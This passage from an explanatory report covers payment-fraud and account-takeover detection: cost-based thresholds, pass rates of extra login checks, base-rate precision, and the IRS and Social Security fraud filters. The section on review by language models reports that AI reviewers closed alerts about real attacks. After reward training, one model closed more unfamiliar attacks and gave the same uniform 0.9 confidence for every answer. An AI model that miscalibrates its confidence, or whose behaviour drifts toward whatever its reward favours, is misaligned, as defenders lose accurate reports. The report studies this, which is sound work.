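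In the other Visa study, a version trained only to detect abnormal behaviour scored 96 percent above the existing system. Training it to predict the next payment as well raised the gain to the reported 111 percent. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on the prediction task. It may have come from the transformer itself, since two older kinds of sequence network gained only 40 and 44 percent.

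Han and colleagues provide the strongest evidence, a live randomised test from June to October 2026. For the first eight weeks, the new model and two existing ones scored payments without intervening, and the researchers counted how much confirmed fraud was among the 0.5 percent of payments each model scored highest. Boosted trees caught 7.4 percent, an existing neural network 16.5 percent and the new model 29.8 percent. Each model then made real decisions under the same limit. The share of payment value lost to chargebacks (payments reversed after a dispute) was 28 percent lower with the new model than with boosted trees. The researchers stopped counting chargebacks 11 days after the test ended, so the results omit later disputes for all three models.

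Because Ant flags at most 0.5 percent of payments, its false positive rate cannot be much above 0.5 percent. Precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, depends on the overall fraud rate, which the company does not disclose. If one payment in 1,000 were fraudulent, the new model would have a precision of about 6 percent, compared with 1.5 percent for boosted trees, but about 94 percent of the payments it flagged would still be legitimate.

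Pretraining helped most where labels were scarce. AlipayHK, a Hong Kong payment business, had only 732 fraudulent payments to train on. The pretrained model caught 27.8 percent of fraud within the 0.5 percent limit using a tenth of the labels, while the same design without pretraining caught 10.4 percent using all of them. But some payments had no history for the model to use, including 77 percent of those in one group of merchants.

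Ant also tested its model on artificial card data from IBM, where it caught 83 percent of fraud within the same limit, nearly three times its rate on live payments. High detection rates on artificial data may be a poor guide to how a model will perform on real customers.

### Scams in which the rightful customer pays

In an account takeover, a thief makes the payment himself, whereas in a customer-authorised scam he persuades the customer to make it. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) gives an example in which a scammer demands about $500 in gift cards, claiming they are the fastest way to prevent a shutoff. When the bank asks the customer whether she made the payment, she truthfully says yes. That answer would resolve a suspected takeover, but it doesn't show whether she was scammed.

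The phone, the connection and the typing are all the customer's, so an identity risk score should be low. This is the payment from her usual phone in the worked example, which has a 4 percent probability of fraud. A one-time code does not help either, because she can enter it correctly.

The remaining evidence is an unusually large payment, a new payee, or a recipient account that has suddenly begun to receive money from many strangers. A model given only the payer's history cannot detect the last of these. Revolut's model has this limitation, which Ostroukhov and colleagues partly blame for its poor result on money laundering, where it scored 47 percent below an existing model that used links between customers. The comparison was somewhat unfair because they did not fine-tune the new model for that task. Still, links between accounts plausibly matter for scams too, because scammers need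 accounts to receive the money.

A bank may learn more about a scam from the customer's own description of events than from her device. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* proposes a system that identifies the type of scam as she tells the bank who contacted her and what they asked for. *Enhancing Trust and Safety in Digital Payments* (2024), a paper on Google Pay in India, describes trained human reviewers as the fallback for scams that models do not easily catch.

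Grouping account takeovers and scams under one "fraud" label can hide a model's failure to detect one of them. If 80 of 100 frauds are takeovers and a model catches 60 of those but none of the 20 scams, its recall is still 60 percent. Neither Revolut nor Ant International reports separate results for the two, so their gains do not show how well the models protect customers who are tricked into paying.

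## Turning a score into a decision: thresholds, extra checks and review

A bank that estimates a 4 percent probability of fraud for a payment still has to decide whether to stop it. Stopping a genuine payment has a cost, because the customer may phone to complain or move to another bank, but letting a fraudulent one through usually costs much more. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule of choosing the decision with the lowest expected cost.

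### The cost rule

Let p be the probability of fraud, C the cost of stopping a legitimate payment and L the loss from letting a fraudulent one through. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected costs are

stop the payment: (1 − p) · C

let it through: p · L

Stopping is cheaper when p · L is greater than (1 − p) · C. Moving the terms with p to one side gives p · (C + L) > C, so the bank should stop the payment when

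p > C/(C + L)

With C = $20 and L = $500, the threshold is 20/520, or 3.8 percent. The payment with a 4 percent probability is just over it. Letting it through has an expected cost of $20, slightly more than the $19.20 expected cost of stopping it.

The threshold is this low because a missed fraud costs 25 times as much as a false positive. At the threshold, 25 out of 26 payments are legitimate. A bank that follows the rule correctly can therefore stop many more honest customers than thieves.

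L also varies from payment to payment. The documentation for scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library, includes a card fraud example in which the cost depends on each transaction's amount. If the bank would lose the whole payment and C stays at $20, the threshold is 29 percent for a $50 payment and 0.4 percent for a $5,000 payment.

The rule works only if p is a real probability. If a model's training data kept only one in eleven legitimate events, as in the account-opening example, an uncorrected output of 3.8 percent means a real probability of about 0.36 percent. If a bank applied the rule to the raw output, it would stop about 275 honest customers for every thief among those scoring at the threshold, so it should correct the output first or raise the threshold to 31 percent. A service also has to convert anomaly scores and Freeman's login score into observed fraud rates before using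 them in the rule.

C is usually the organisation's own cost, which may have little to do with the harm to the user. *Towards a Risk-Cost Model for Financial Adaptive Authentication* suggests estimating the cost of an extra check as what the company would have earned from the users who give up. By this measure, a check costs almost nothing if users have nowhere else to go, however much trouble it causes them. Benefit claimants, for example, cannot take their claims to a competing agency.

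Suppose that a wrongly stopped payment costs the bank $20 and the customer $180 in late fees and lost time. Counting both raises C from $20 to $200 and the threshold from 3.8 to 29 percent. Counting only the bank's losses in L can make the threshold too high. If a bank does not refund scam victims, its own loss is small, and under the rule it would let through payments that are ruinous for the customer.

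### Thresholds set by an alert budget

Security teams often have too few confirmed attacks to turn scores into probabilities, but they can instead set the threshold by the number of alerts that staff can review. Ghantasala and colleagues set it at the score that a share k/N of recent events exceeded, where k is the number of alerts the team can handle a day and N is the number of events the system scores a day. In their test, the system scored about 820 user-days each day and the limit was ten alerts, so they set the threshold to flag the top 1.2 percent.

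The actual number of alerts varies because new scores do not follow exactly the same pattern as old ones. With a budget of ten alerts a day, different versions of the detector averaged between 5.9 and 16.3.

This method needs only a ranking of events, but it doesn't account for what is at stake. The team reviews ten alerts a day, even during a wave of attacks. A fixed budget also catches a smaller share of attacks as an organisation grows. Canale simulated a company of 200 people with about 415,000 log events a day, modelled on what Google has published about its infrastructure. With ten times the people and traffic, the share of attacks that one detector found within ten false positives a day fell from 62 to 32 percent.

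The cost rule can show whether a review budget is too small. Suppose a bank's staff can review 500 payments a day, and the 500th on the list has a 15 percent probability of fraud. The next payment, at 14 percent, goes through unreviewed with an expected loss of $70. If a review costs $10 and reviewers are usually right, the bank would save money by hiring more reviewers.

The limits in the studies of account opening and of Ant International's payments also cap a resource, but they cap interruptions to customers instead of staff time.

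### What each response does to a legitimate user

A threshold only determines who gets a response. How much a false positive matters depends largely on what that response is.

| Response | Effect on a legitimate user | Effect on a thief |
|---|---|---|
| Silent monitoring | None, apart from the loss of privacy | He keeps his access while staff watch |
| Extra check | A brief interruption if she can pass, a lockout if she cannot | He gets in only if he can pass too |
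| Delay | She waits for her money or access | The owner and the bank have time to notice him |
| Human review | She waits and may have to answer questions | He fails if the reviewer judges correctly |
| Block | She loses access until she can appeal | He fails |

An action lower in the table can do less harm than one above it. A block that a customer can lift with one phone call may be less harmful than an extra check sent to a phone she no longer owns. Delaying a card payment by an hour is a nuisance, but delaying a benefit payment by weeks can leave someone unable to pay the rent.

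A login notification is milder than an extra check because the service lets the login through and only tells the owner the time, location and device. *Understanding Users’ Interaction with Login Notifications* (2022) found that people recognised notifications about their own logins but needed more help to stop malicious logins. A notification therefore does little harm to a legitimate user, but the service should not rely on the owner to stop a thief.

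Another option is to delay the extra check until the user tries to do something sensitive. *Adaptive Authorization as a Second Line of Defense* (2026) describes step-up authentication, in which a service can demand stronger or more recent proof of identity before it fulfils such a request. A bank could show a customer her balance when she logs in on a new laptop, and require a code only when she adds a payee. Many falsely flagged customers would then never face the check. But a thief could still read her statements, so this approach is better suited to accounts where the main danger is lost money than to accounts that hold medical records.

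Human review is slower than automatic action but can stop more attacks. In Canale's simulation, automatic containment stopped 17 attacks after a median of 8.9 minutes and left six alerts a day for people to review. Two of the 16 automatic actions each day affected legitimate activity. When a person reviewed every alert, the company stopped 32 attacks after a median of 28.7 minutes, which required 76 reviews a day. Ghantasala and colleagues expect organisations to automate responses to well-understood threats and to require human approval before restricting anyone's access.

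### How many people pass an extra check

An extra check helps only if legitimate users pass it more often than thieves do. Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, measured this at Google with more than 350,000 attempted takeovers and 1.2 million checks on groups made up mostly or entirely of legitimate users. The data is from 2017 and 2018, and habits have changed since then.

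The table shows results for phishers, for attackers who had targeted a particular person, and for users who logged in from an unfamiliar device and network. "Stopped" includes attackers who gave up or tried another check, but the last column leaves out users who did so. A dash means there were too few cases for a useful figure.

| Extra check | Phishers stopped | Targeted attackers stopped | Users who passed | Users who answered correctly, if they answered |
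|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tap "yes" on a phone | 99% | 90% | 38% | 87% |
| Enter a code from a text message | 96% | 76% | 62% | 93% |
| Enter a code sent to a backup email address | 92% | – | 5% | 94% |
| Answer a security question | 93% | – | 48% | 77% |
| Give the backup email address | 68% | – | 66% | 86% |
| Give the phone number on the account | 26% | – | 65% | 86% |
| Give the last login location | 10% | – | 77% | 89% |

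Checks that require the user's phone stopped nearly all phishers but also many users. Most of these users gave up or looked for another option rather than making a mistake, often presumably because they did not have the phone with them. When the code was sent to a backup address, 92 percent of users abandoned the login.

Phishers passed the last two checks in the table more often than users did. On the location question, 90 percent of phishers passed and 77 percent of users did, so a correct answer was slight evidence that the person was a phisher. The comparison is rough, because Google asked such questions only when an account had no stronger check available, and the two groups may have been signing in to different kinds of account. These questions may still be useful against automated attacks, because even asking for the backup email address stopped 73 percent of bots.

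Google chose the strongest check that it thought the owner could pass. It preferred checks on a phone, then codes sent to a backup address, then questions. A user who failed could not move on to an easier type of check, because a thief could have done the same. So she might stay locked out until she got back to a familiar device or network.

Only 47.8 percent of logins with an extra check succeeded in the same session, compared with 89.5 percent of password-only logins from familiar devices or networks. Within a week, 97.3 percent of users who had faced a check got into their accounts, as did 95.8 percent of the password-only group. Some of the remaining 2.7 percent were probably thieves, and others may not have tried again. But at that rate, if a service checks a million people, 27,000 will not have got in after a week. Those who get in later that week may still miss something urgent, such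 as a boarding pass they needed the same day.

*DuoLungo* (2026) is newer but narrower. It studied Duo, a service that asks users to approve a login on their phone after they have entered the right password. Of the failures it recorded, 84.89 percent were requests that expired before the user approved them. Some users did not have their phone with them, and some notifications may not have arrived. This fits Google's finding that people fail such checks mainly because they cannot respond, but the figure is a share of failures, so it does not show how often the checks fail.

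### When an extra check is worth its cost

These pass rates can go into the cost rule. Suppose the check itself costs K in inconvenience, a share a of thieves pass it and a share g of legitimate users pass it. If a legitimate user who fails costs as much as one whom the service blocks, the expected cost of a check is

K + p · a · L + (1 − p) · (1 − g) · C

*Towards a Risk-Cost Model for Financial Adaptive Authentication* has a similar formula but assumes that the check is equally reliable for thieves and legitimate users. Google's figures contradict this. Text-message checks blocked 96 percent of phishers but let through 62 percent of legitimate users.

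With these two rates, the earlier values of C and L and an inconvenience of $1, the cheapest decisions are:

- below a 1.8 percent probability of fraud, let the user in;
- from 1.8 to 35 percent, demand an extra check;
- above 35 percent, block.

Without an extra check, the service would block everyone with a probability above 3.8 percent. At 10 percent, a check reduces the expected cost from $18 to about $10, even though 38 percent of legitimate users fail it.

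The lower threshold depends heavily on what counts as a failure. If the service ignores temporary lockouts and counts the 97.3 percent who get in within a week as passing, the threshold drops from 1.8 to about 0.3 percent, and the service would check many more people.

### How services and administrators choose their responses

Large services reveal little about their settings, so researchers test them from outside. In November and December 2022, Makowski and Pöhn logged in to 14 invented accounts at Google, Amazon and Facebook under different conditions for *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited* (2023).

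Google's response depended on how the user had created the account. When the researchers logged in from public Wi-Fi, Google demanded an extra check only for accounts that had needed a phone number at registration. It let them straight into accounts created on an Android phone without a number, even if they had added a number later. After some changes to the browser, Google also made them reset the passwords for two accounts.

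Amazon typically responded by asking for the password again and showing a puzzle. This slows down a program that guesses passwords, but someone who has stolen the password can type it again.

Facebook gave no reason when it blocked some accounts after logins from abroad. The researchers could lift a suspension by uploading a photo of the user, but further logins led to another suspension. A real customer in this position would not know whether to change her password, wait or stop using a VPN.

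The accounts were new and had fake owners, so the three services may have treated them as riskier than ordinary customers' accounts. The test shows that a single service can respond differently for reasons users cannot see, but not how often real users face each response.

Smaller organisations usually buy a system and choose its responses themselves. The Microsoft product, for example, lets employers decide what each risk level triggers. According to Makowski and Pöhn, Markert and colleagues studied how administrators would configure such systems and concluded that a default setting is important for guiding them. A vendor's defaults may therefore affect many people the vendor has never studied, such as the patients of a clinic whose only administrator accepted the suggested values.

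### Known business activity and other exceptions

Organisations can also remove false alarms after the system scores an event and before anyone acts on the score. The simplest way is to filter out activity with a known explanation, such as a planned migration. The Wells Fargo design includes such a filter, but Ghantasala and colleagues could not measure its effect on the Los Alamos data.

In Canale's simulation, the system spent a 12-hour warm-up recording which detection rules fired on the ordinary activity of each person or device, and then suppressed those alerts. False positives fell from 4,310 to 62 a day, and the share of attacks caught fell from 69 to 60 percent.

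That is a very good tradeoff, but it did not hold for new types of attack. The tuned rules caught 85 percent of attacks whose types existed when Canale tuned them, and 22 percent of attacks from ten types he added later.

### Combining unusual with suspicious evidence

A rare company VPN is unusual but harmless, whereas a VPN that criminals favour is suspicious even if many people use it. Drew, Brautbar and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning*, combine both kinds of evidence at the security company CrowdStrike. Their system looks for people who misuse the company's own platform, for example an intruder who logs in with a customer's stolen account and switches off security alerts. It works as follows:

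1. An isolation forest gives each event an anomaly score A, and the system drops the ordinary events.
2. Investigators have ranked possible risk factors from "somewhat good" to "extremely bad". The system uses these ranks to calculate a score for each source of data, such as the browser or the IP address. The worst rank present has the most influence, and repeats add less and less: t factors of that rank contribute W · (1 − e^(−αt)), where W is the weight of the rank and α controls how quickly the effect levels off.
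3. The system adds up the scores from all sources and the anomaly score, each with its own weight, and rescales the total to a number N between 0 and 1.
4. It divides N by 1 + w · (1 − A), where w is another weight, which lowers the score of events that are suspicious but not very unusual.

For example, if N is 0.6 and w is 1, an event with an anomaly score of 0.95 gets a final score of 0.57, and one with an anomaly score of 0.3 gets 0.35.

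In a five-month live test, investigators confirmed 23 of the 173 alerts they reviewed from this system, a precision of 13.3 percent. They confirmed 71 of 1,925 alerts from the existing hand-written rules, or 3.7 percent. The new system also raised 57.6 percent fewer alerts. This is strong evidence that it makes better use of investigators' time, although about 87 percent of its reviewed alerts were still false.

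There is still reason to keep the rules. They found three times as many cases in total, because investigators reviewed eleven times as many of their alerts. The two methods also seem to find different cases. The rules had missed 19 of the new system's 23 cases, at least among their high and critical alerts.

The new system caught 11 of 28 past cases (39 percent), while the rules caught one (4 percent). It also raised 30 percent fewer alerts. Drew and colleagues tuned the weights on the same historical data, so the 39 percent is probably optimistic.

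### Microsoft's graph-based method

Wang, Hallgren and Larson (2024), in *A Graph-based Framework for Reducing False Positives in Authentication Alerts*, try to prevent false alarms at the scoring stage. They argue that earlier models represent logins either as a stream of events or as a series of snapshots of a login graph, and that neither is detailed enough on its own. As a result, a legitimate computer that behaves differently from the others can look like an attacker.

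Their model uses both views. It learns to tell real connections from invented ones, so it needs no labelled attacks. The researchers make the invented connections by rewiring real ones, and filter out any that could be genuine or are too easy to recognise. They tested the method on four months of logins from 125 organisations, a much broader sample than the single Los Alamos network. But their abstract gives no figures for the reduction in false positives or for missed attacks.

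### Expert-written categories and a second model

An alert is easier to handle if it names the likely problem. The second model in the Wells Fargo design learns threat categories from the experts' rules and an "expected" category from alerts that analysts have dismissed. If the model does not recognise an event, it can send the event to an expert without a category.

The reject option has two tests. The model must be confident enough in its chosen category, and the event must not be too far from the training examples in that category. The limit for the second test is the distance within which 95 percent of known examples fall.

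Ghantasala and colleagues tested this stage on 200 simulated events, 40 in each of five categories such as password guessing and broken automated services. The second model had a macro-F1 score of 0.88, compared with 0.72 for the experts' rules. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each category, then averages the results across categories, and a perfect score is 1. This test assumed that the anomaly detector had flagged every event. When the second model was given only the events the detector actually flagged, it had three or four examples per category to learn from and scored zero.

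To test the reject option, the researchers removed one category at a time from training. The model rejected 92.5 percent of events in which an intruder explored many computers, but only 3 to 30 percent of events in the other four categories. It put 60 percent of unfamiliar password-guessing attacks and 83 percent of unfamiliar slow, quiet attacks in the "expected" category, so analysts would not have seen them.

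The second model, meant to remove false alarms, did even worse on red-team activity at Los Alamos. The detector had correctly flagged seven days of this activity, but the second model labelled six of them "expected" and would have removed those alerts.

### Review by language models

A language model can read an alert, the events behind it and information about the user, and then close the alert or pass it to an analyst. Canale tested two Google models in this role on a simulated period in which the detectors had found 39 attacks. He counted an attack as lost if the model closed every alert about it.

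| Reviewer | False positives a day that reached analysts | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|
| No language model | 32.7 | 0 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite with limits | 7.3 | 11 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 of 39 |

Both models removed about 90 percent of the false positives but also missed 31 to 44 percent of the attacks. Under the limits in the third row, the model could close an alert only if it output a confidence of at least 0.9 and the risk score was below 0.9.

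Canale then built a more cautious system with better detectors. It sent severe signals and alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more straight to analysts, which left the model to decide only 25 of the 127 detected attacks. With Gemini 4, false positives fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day and no attacks were lost. In three new simulated periods, the model lost four of the 23 attacks left to it. The drop in false positives is large and far fewer attacks are lost than before, but losing none in the first test was partly luck.

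The review is affordable, since a call to Gemini 4 cost about one cent and took about seven seconds. However, the evidence comes from a simulation in which attacks were far more common than at a real company. The review also cannot catch attacks that the detectors miss, and the whole system found only 14 of 81 attacks of the types that Canale had excluded from tuning.

He also trained a small open model to review alerts, using rewards that implicitly set a threshold for sending an alert to an analyst. For a false positive, the reward was 1 for closing the alert and 0 for sending it. For a real attack, the reward was −1 for closing and 0.5 for sending. If p is the probability of an attack, the average reward is 1 − 2p for closing and 0.5p for sending, so closing has the higher average reward whenever p is below 40 percent. With the costs in the bank example, the threshold for acting was 3.8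 percent.

Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36 percent of alerts about unfamiliar types of attack. Afterwards, the figure ranged from 43 to 86 percent across six runs. Canale considers the reward a plausible cause but could not prove it, and a penalty five times as large for closing an attack gave mixed results. A second round of ordinary training on labelled examples lowered the figure to 13 percent. Every answer from the trained versions had a stated confidence of 0.9, so a threshold based on stated confidence would not have stopped any of their mistakes.

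## Why most alerts are false when fraud is rare

The same detector can produce mostly correct or mostly false alerts, depending on the base rate of attacks. If it wrongly flags one legitimate login in a hundred, most of its alerts would be correct at a service where one login in ten is an attack, but nearly all would be false at a service where one login in 100,000 is an attack.

### From the base rate to precision

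Let b be the base rate, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate. Of all events, a share b · t is fraudulent and flagged, and a share (1 − b) · f is legitimate and flagged. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = b · t / (b · t + (1 − b) · f)

This is Bayes' theorem, which turns the probability of an alert given fraud into the probability of fraud given an alert. In the invented service with 10,000 logins a day, b was 1 percent, t was 66 percent and f was 2 percent. The precision is therefore 0.0066/(0.0066 + 0.0198), or 25 percent, the same as the result from the counts.

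The ratio of true to false alerts is easier to work with:

true alerts / false alerts = [b/(1 − b)] · [t/f]

The first bracket depends on how many criminals attack the service, and the second on how well the detector separates them from everyone else. In the invented service, the ratio of true to false alerts is 1/99 × 33, or one to three. If fraud becomes ten times rarer, the second bracket has to become about ten times larger to keep the same precision.

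In the next table, the detector always catches 78 percent of fraud and flags 1 percent of legitimate events.

| Base rate | Precision | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.7% | 0.01 |
| 1% | 44% | 1.3 |
| 0.1% | 7% | 13 |
| 0.01% | 0.8% | 128 |
| 0.0007% (known takeovers at Telenor) | 0.05% | 1,838 |

The first row resembles a laboratory test with equal numbers of attacks and legitimate events. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends precision and recall for judging detectors of rare events, but warns that both can mislead if the test data contains too many attacks. It also advises researchers to relate false positives to the number of legitimate events, so readers can see how much work the alerts would create.

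The base-rate fallacy is judging an alert by the detector's accuracy while forgetting how rare fraud is. Stefan Axelsson applied the idea to intrusion detection in 2000, arguing that a useful detector needs a very low false positive rate as well as a high true positive rate. Erbacher (2022) complains in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that people in the field still have no clear idea how low the false positive rate must be.

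### How low the rate would have to be at Telenor

In login data from one Telenor service, Wiefling and colleagues counted 12.5 million successful logins and 87 known takeovers, a base rate of about seven in a million. A detector that caught 68 of the takeovers (78 percent) and flagged 1 percent of legitimate logins would raise 125,000 false alarms, and about one alert in 1,840 would be real. For true and false alerts to be equally common, it could raise only 68 false alarms in the whole year, a false positive rate of about five in a million.

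The assumed false-positive rate of 1 percent is low. In the researchers' replay, the threshold that caught 68 takeovers also triggered a check at every sixth login for the median customer with 12 logins. If that rate held for everyone, there would be about 2.1 million false alarms, and only one in 30,600 alerts would be a real case.

Catching more thieves would hardly change this. If a detector caught all 87 but still had a 1 percent false positive rate, one in 1,440 alerts would be correct. Halving the false positive rate would help more, making one in 920 alerts correct.

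Takeovers that Telenor never discovered would also raise the share of alerts that are real, because some apparent false alarms would be correct. If there were ten times as many takeovers as the known number and the detector caught the same share of them, one alert in 185 would be real. For half of the alerts to be real, there would have to have been about 158,000 takeovers, 1,800 times the known number.

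If only one alert in 1,840 is a real takeover, manual review would be hopeless, because analysts would have to read about 340 alerts a day to find one takeover every five days. The false alerts are more bearable if each alert only triggers an automatic extra check. With 3.3 million customers, 125,000 checks a year is one for every 26 customers.

However, the service should not treat a failed check as proof of theft. At Google, a code sent by text message stopped 96 percent of phishers, but 38 percent of legitimate users did not complete the check. If the service had the same results, about 65 thieves and 47,500 owners would fail. A person who fails is about two and a half times as likely to be a thief as before the check, but more than 99 percent of those who fail are the rightful owners.

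### The tax filters of 2024

Tax refunds attract more fraud than Telenor's logins, but the IRS's identity theft filters also select far more honest filers than confirmed thieves. In 2024 they selected 4.4 million returns, of which 2.4 million were legitimate. TIGTA's *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention* (2026) shows that the legitimate share was similar in earlier years, averaging 59 percent from 2018 to 2022 and ranging from 47 to 63 percent.

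Another 185,000 selected returns were confirmed thefts, and about 1.8 million were still unresolved in late December. The filters' precision depends almost entirely on how many of the unresolved returns were filed by thieves.

| Assumption about the 1.8 million unresolved returns | Precision | Share of legitimate returns selected |
|---|---|---|
| All fraudulent | 45% | 1.5% |
| Half fraudulent | 25% | 2.0% |
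| All legitimate | 4% | 2.6% |

Even these limits are approximate, because the returns counted as confirmed thefts may include a few from honest people who failed the identity check. The IRS also uses a weekly analysis to release returns that are unlikely to be theft, without checking who filed them. It released almost 634,000 this way for the processing years 2023 to 2025, and thieves may have filed some of them.

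The filters look somewhat better when measured in money. Confirmed thefts made up 4 percent of the selected returns but about 10 percent of the refunds claimed on them ($4.2 billion of $42.5 billion).

The IRS sets goals for the share of its selected returns that are legitimate. In a reply published by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, it gave its 2017 goal as 49 percent. But this share depends on how many returns thieves file as well as on how many honest filers' returns the IRS selects. If thieves had filed enough extra returns in 2024 to double the 2 million selections not known to be legitimate, the legitimate share would have fallen from 55 to 38 percent, even though the IRS would still have selected the returns of the same 2.4 million honest people. A goal for the false positive rate, the share of honest filers' returns that are selected, would not depend on the number of thieves.

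### What happened when the IRS widened its filters

Until 2024, some of the filters skipped returns with a certain characteristic, which TIGTA blacked out in the published audit. The IRS noticed more theft on such returns and changed the criteria. It selected 263,000 of them in 2024, up from 78,000 in 2023, and the share of selected returns that were legitimate rose from 22 to 50 percent.

The 50 percent figure understates the share of legitimate returns among those the change added, because it also includes returns the IRS would have selected anyway. The number of legitimate returns selected rose from about 17,000 to 131,500, while the number of possibly fraudulent ones rose from about 61,000 to 131,500. About 62 percent of the 185,000 additional selections were therefore legitimate. This calculation is rough because the amount of fraud also changed between the two years and the IRS was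 still reviewing some of the returns.

Widening a filter usually raises the share of alerts that are false, because the most suspicious cases are already selected. Better information can catch more fraud without the same increase. By 15 April 2024, taxpayers had filed 20 million returns reporting pension and similar income. For 15 million of them, the IRS did not have the payer's matching form when the taxpayer filed, partly because payers have until 31 March to send it. TIGTA recommended asking Congress for an earlier deadline, and the IRS agreed. The IRS estimates that earlier forms could protect another $944 million over ten years.

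### How far the tax filters are learned models

The audit does not say how many of the 76 filters use machine learning, but earlier reports describe a mixture of methods. *Tax Fraud and Noncompliance* (2018), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), describes the IRS's main system, the Return Review Program. The program combined predictive models, over 1,000 yes-or-no rules and a clustering tool that grouped similar returns. Its filters used all three to select returns whose scores exceeded a threshold, which the IRS set partly according to how many returns its staff could review. A second system, the Dependent Database, was based on rules.

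TIGTA's *The Return Review Program Increases Fraud Detection* (2017) reports that IRS staff described machine-learned models as the primary detection method. It also compares the program with an older system in the 2015 filing season, when the IRS still ran both.

| Which system selected the return | Confirmed thefts | Legitimate share of selections |
|---|---|---|
| Only the Return Review Program | 256,204 | 28.6% |
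| Only the Dependent Database | 128,605 | 64.7% |
| Only the older system | 9,416 | 32.5% |
| More than one system | 306,335 | 8.6% |

A much smaller share of the returns selected by the mainly learned system were legitimate than of those selected by the rules-based one. This doesn't prove that learning was the reason, because the two systems were designed to find different returns. The last row is better evidence for using several systems together. If they make different mistakes, a return that more than one of them selects is much more likely to be fraudulent.

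All four percentages may be too low. According to GAO, the IRS treated a return as confirmed theft if the filer did not respond, and some of those filers were presumably honest. The IRS also used its review outcomes to improve its filters. A model trained on such outcomes could learn to select honest people who are unlikely to answer letters.

The threshold can matter more than the choice of method. Before the 2017 filing season, the IRS tested an important model for detecting thieves who had a lot of real data about their victims. At the lowest of four detection targets, 7 percent of the returns it selected were legitimate, and at the highest, 50 percent were. The previous year's model had rates of 11 and 63 percent at the same targets. The new model selected a smaller share of legitimate returns at both targets, but its share at the highest target was still far larger than the old model's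 at the lowest.

Recent official descriptions differ on whether the Return Review Program is artificial intelligence. In a privacy assessment, the IRS (2025) calls it automated "anomaly detection" but answers "No" to a question about using AI. A description on a government contracting site, HigherGov's *Return Review Program (RRP)*, mentions "leading-edge, machine learning technologies". Definitions may explain part of the difference, since government guidance required agencies to list every regression model as AI in 2023 but not in 2024 (GAO, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

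Learned models very probably contribute to the tax selections, but nobody outside the IRS can tell how many of the 2.4 million legitimate returns those models selected and how many hand-written rules selected. FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows* found only two tools in use with a fraud-fighting component on the IRS's public list of AI tools, one of which assesses the output of several machine-learning models before a person reviews the result. But GAO counted 18 operational AI uses for tax compliance and fraud in June 2025, and the IRS could withhold 65 of its 126 AI uses of all kinds from the public list.

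### What the IRS gets in return

The filters do stop a great deal of theft. For 2016, the IRS estimated that thieves tried to claim at least $12.2 billion in refunds and that it stopped $10.6 billion of this, though GAO cautions that undetectable fraud is hard to estimate. TIGTA's count for 2024 and most of 2025 is $7 billion. The filters may also deter some thieves from filing at all, a benefit these figures leave out.

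The IRS gave a much larger figure in October 2026, when it said it had protected about $38 billion from identity theft in one fiscal year, Newsroom America reported. This is close to the $39.6 billion in refunds claimed on all the returns the filters selected in 2025, including legitimate ones. If the IRS counted every refund it held, the $38 billion includes money it later paid to honest people.

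The IRS also argues that a missed theft harms the victim far more than a false alarm harms an honest filer. When a selected filer proves her identity, the IRS posts her return within 13 days on average. If a thief's return gets through, the real taxpayer must ask a separate unit for help. TIGTA reviewed 114 of that unit's cases closed in fiscal 2023 and found that they took an average of 655 days, according to FedScoop's *IRS mired in backlog of identity theft cases, report finds* (2026). Only four met the IRS's goal of 120 days. At the end of fiscal 2025, 315,740 cases were still open.

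As a rough guide, if a false alarm means losing 13 days and a missed theft means losing 655, selecting a return is worthwhile when the probability of theft exceeds 13/(13 + 655), or about 2 percent. Even the lowest estimate of the filters' precision is above this threshold, though the probability of theft may be below it for the least suspicious returns they select.

But the 13 days begin only after the filer has proved her identity. They leave out the time before that and everyone who never proves their identity, and TIGTA did not assess either. If the average false alarm delays a filer by 60 days, the break-even point is about 8 percent, and the answer depends on who filed the unresolved returns.

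The argument also depends partly on the IRS's own delays. The IRS resolved 54 percent of victim-reported cases within 30 days of a staff member taking them on, so much of the wait was for a case to be taken on. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Reduce Average Time to Resolve Identity Theft Victim Assistance Cases* calls for cutting the average time from nearly two years to four months. At 120 days per victim and 13 per false alarm, the break-even point would rise from 2 to about 10 percent. Helping victims faster would therefore weaken the case for selecting so many honest filers.

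### The Social Security phone check

In March 2025, an engineer from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team in the Trump administration, said on television that fraudsters made 40 percent of the calls to change bank details at the Social Security Administration. According to the agency, 40 percent of its bank-detail fraud involved phone calls. The engineer had confused the share of calls that are fraudulent with the share of frauds that involve a call. When fraud is rare, the share of calls that are fraudulent can be tiny even if a large share of frauds involve a call.

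In April the Social Security Administration began using an anti-fraud algorithm to check benefit claims made by phone. *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA* cites internal documents, obtained by Nextgov/FCW, that cover over 110,000 claims. The algorithm flagged less than 1 percent of them, and only two had a high probability of being fraudulent. An employee said TransUnion and Pindrop supplied the agency's phone fraud detection, but the reporting does not establish whether a machine-learning model made the decisions.

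Most of the harm came from delays caused by the check itself rather than from false positives, so a low false positive rate did not protect honest applicants. Staff held claims for three days to run the check, including claims that the algorithm then found unremarkable. According to an internal document, the new procedure slowed retirement claims by 25 percent. If all 110,000 claims waited the full three days, applicants waited a combined 165,000 days for each likely fraud.

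The algorithm may have missed some fraud, so fraud in phone claims may be more common than the two likely cases suggest. Missed fraud would hardly justify the three-day hold, though, because holding a claim achieves nothing when the check fails to find the fraud. The agency removed the hold in May, and a spokesperson said it was refining the algorithm to flag only the claims most likely to be fraudulent.

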